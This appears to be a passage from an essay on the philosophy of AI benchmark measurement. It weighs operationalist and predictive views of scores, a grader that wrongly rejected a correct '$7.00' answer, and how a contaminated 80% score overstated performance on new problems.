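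Song and colleagues are suspicious of benchmarks, but they accept that producing correct answers in a fixed format is a real competence with practical uses. Jo and Wilson discuss a related view, on which the main purpose of a benchmark is to predict what happens after deployment, such as safety incidents or how satisfied users are. On that view, a score doesn't have to reflect a hidden ability, as long as its predictions come true. Jo and Wilson agree that prediction matters, but they reply that a theory of capability helps to explain what a score predicts and why its predictions sometimes fail.

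The rejected "$7.00" is a harder case for the operationalist. If the procedure is to run this particular grading program, the answer was wrong by definition and the program needs no repair. But the benchmark was meant to count correct answers, and "$7.00" is correct. The operationalist can accept this by defining the procedure as counting correct answers, which the program failed to do. The score itself was then erroneous, and the reference value is the count a careful person would have reached with a correct key.

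The operationalist still has to explain what makes the interpretation of a contaminated score wrong. If someone reads a score of 80% as a forecast for new problems and the system solves 69% of them, the forecast is off by 11 percentage points. Evaluators can estimate this error by giving the system new problems. Reading the 80% as coding ability is a broader claim, and no one set of new problems is enough to determine how far off it is.
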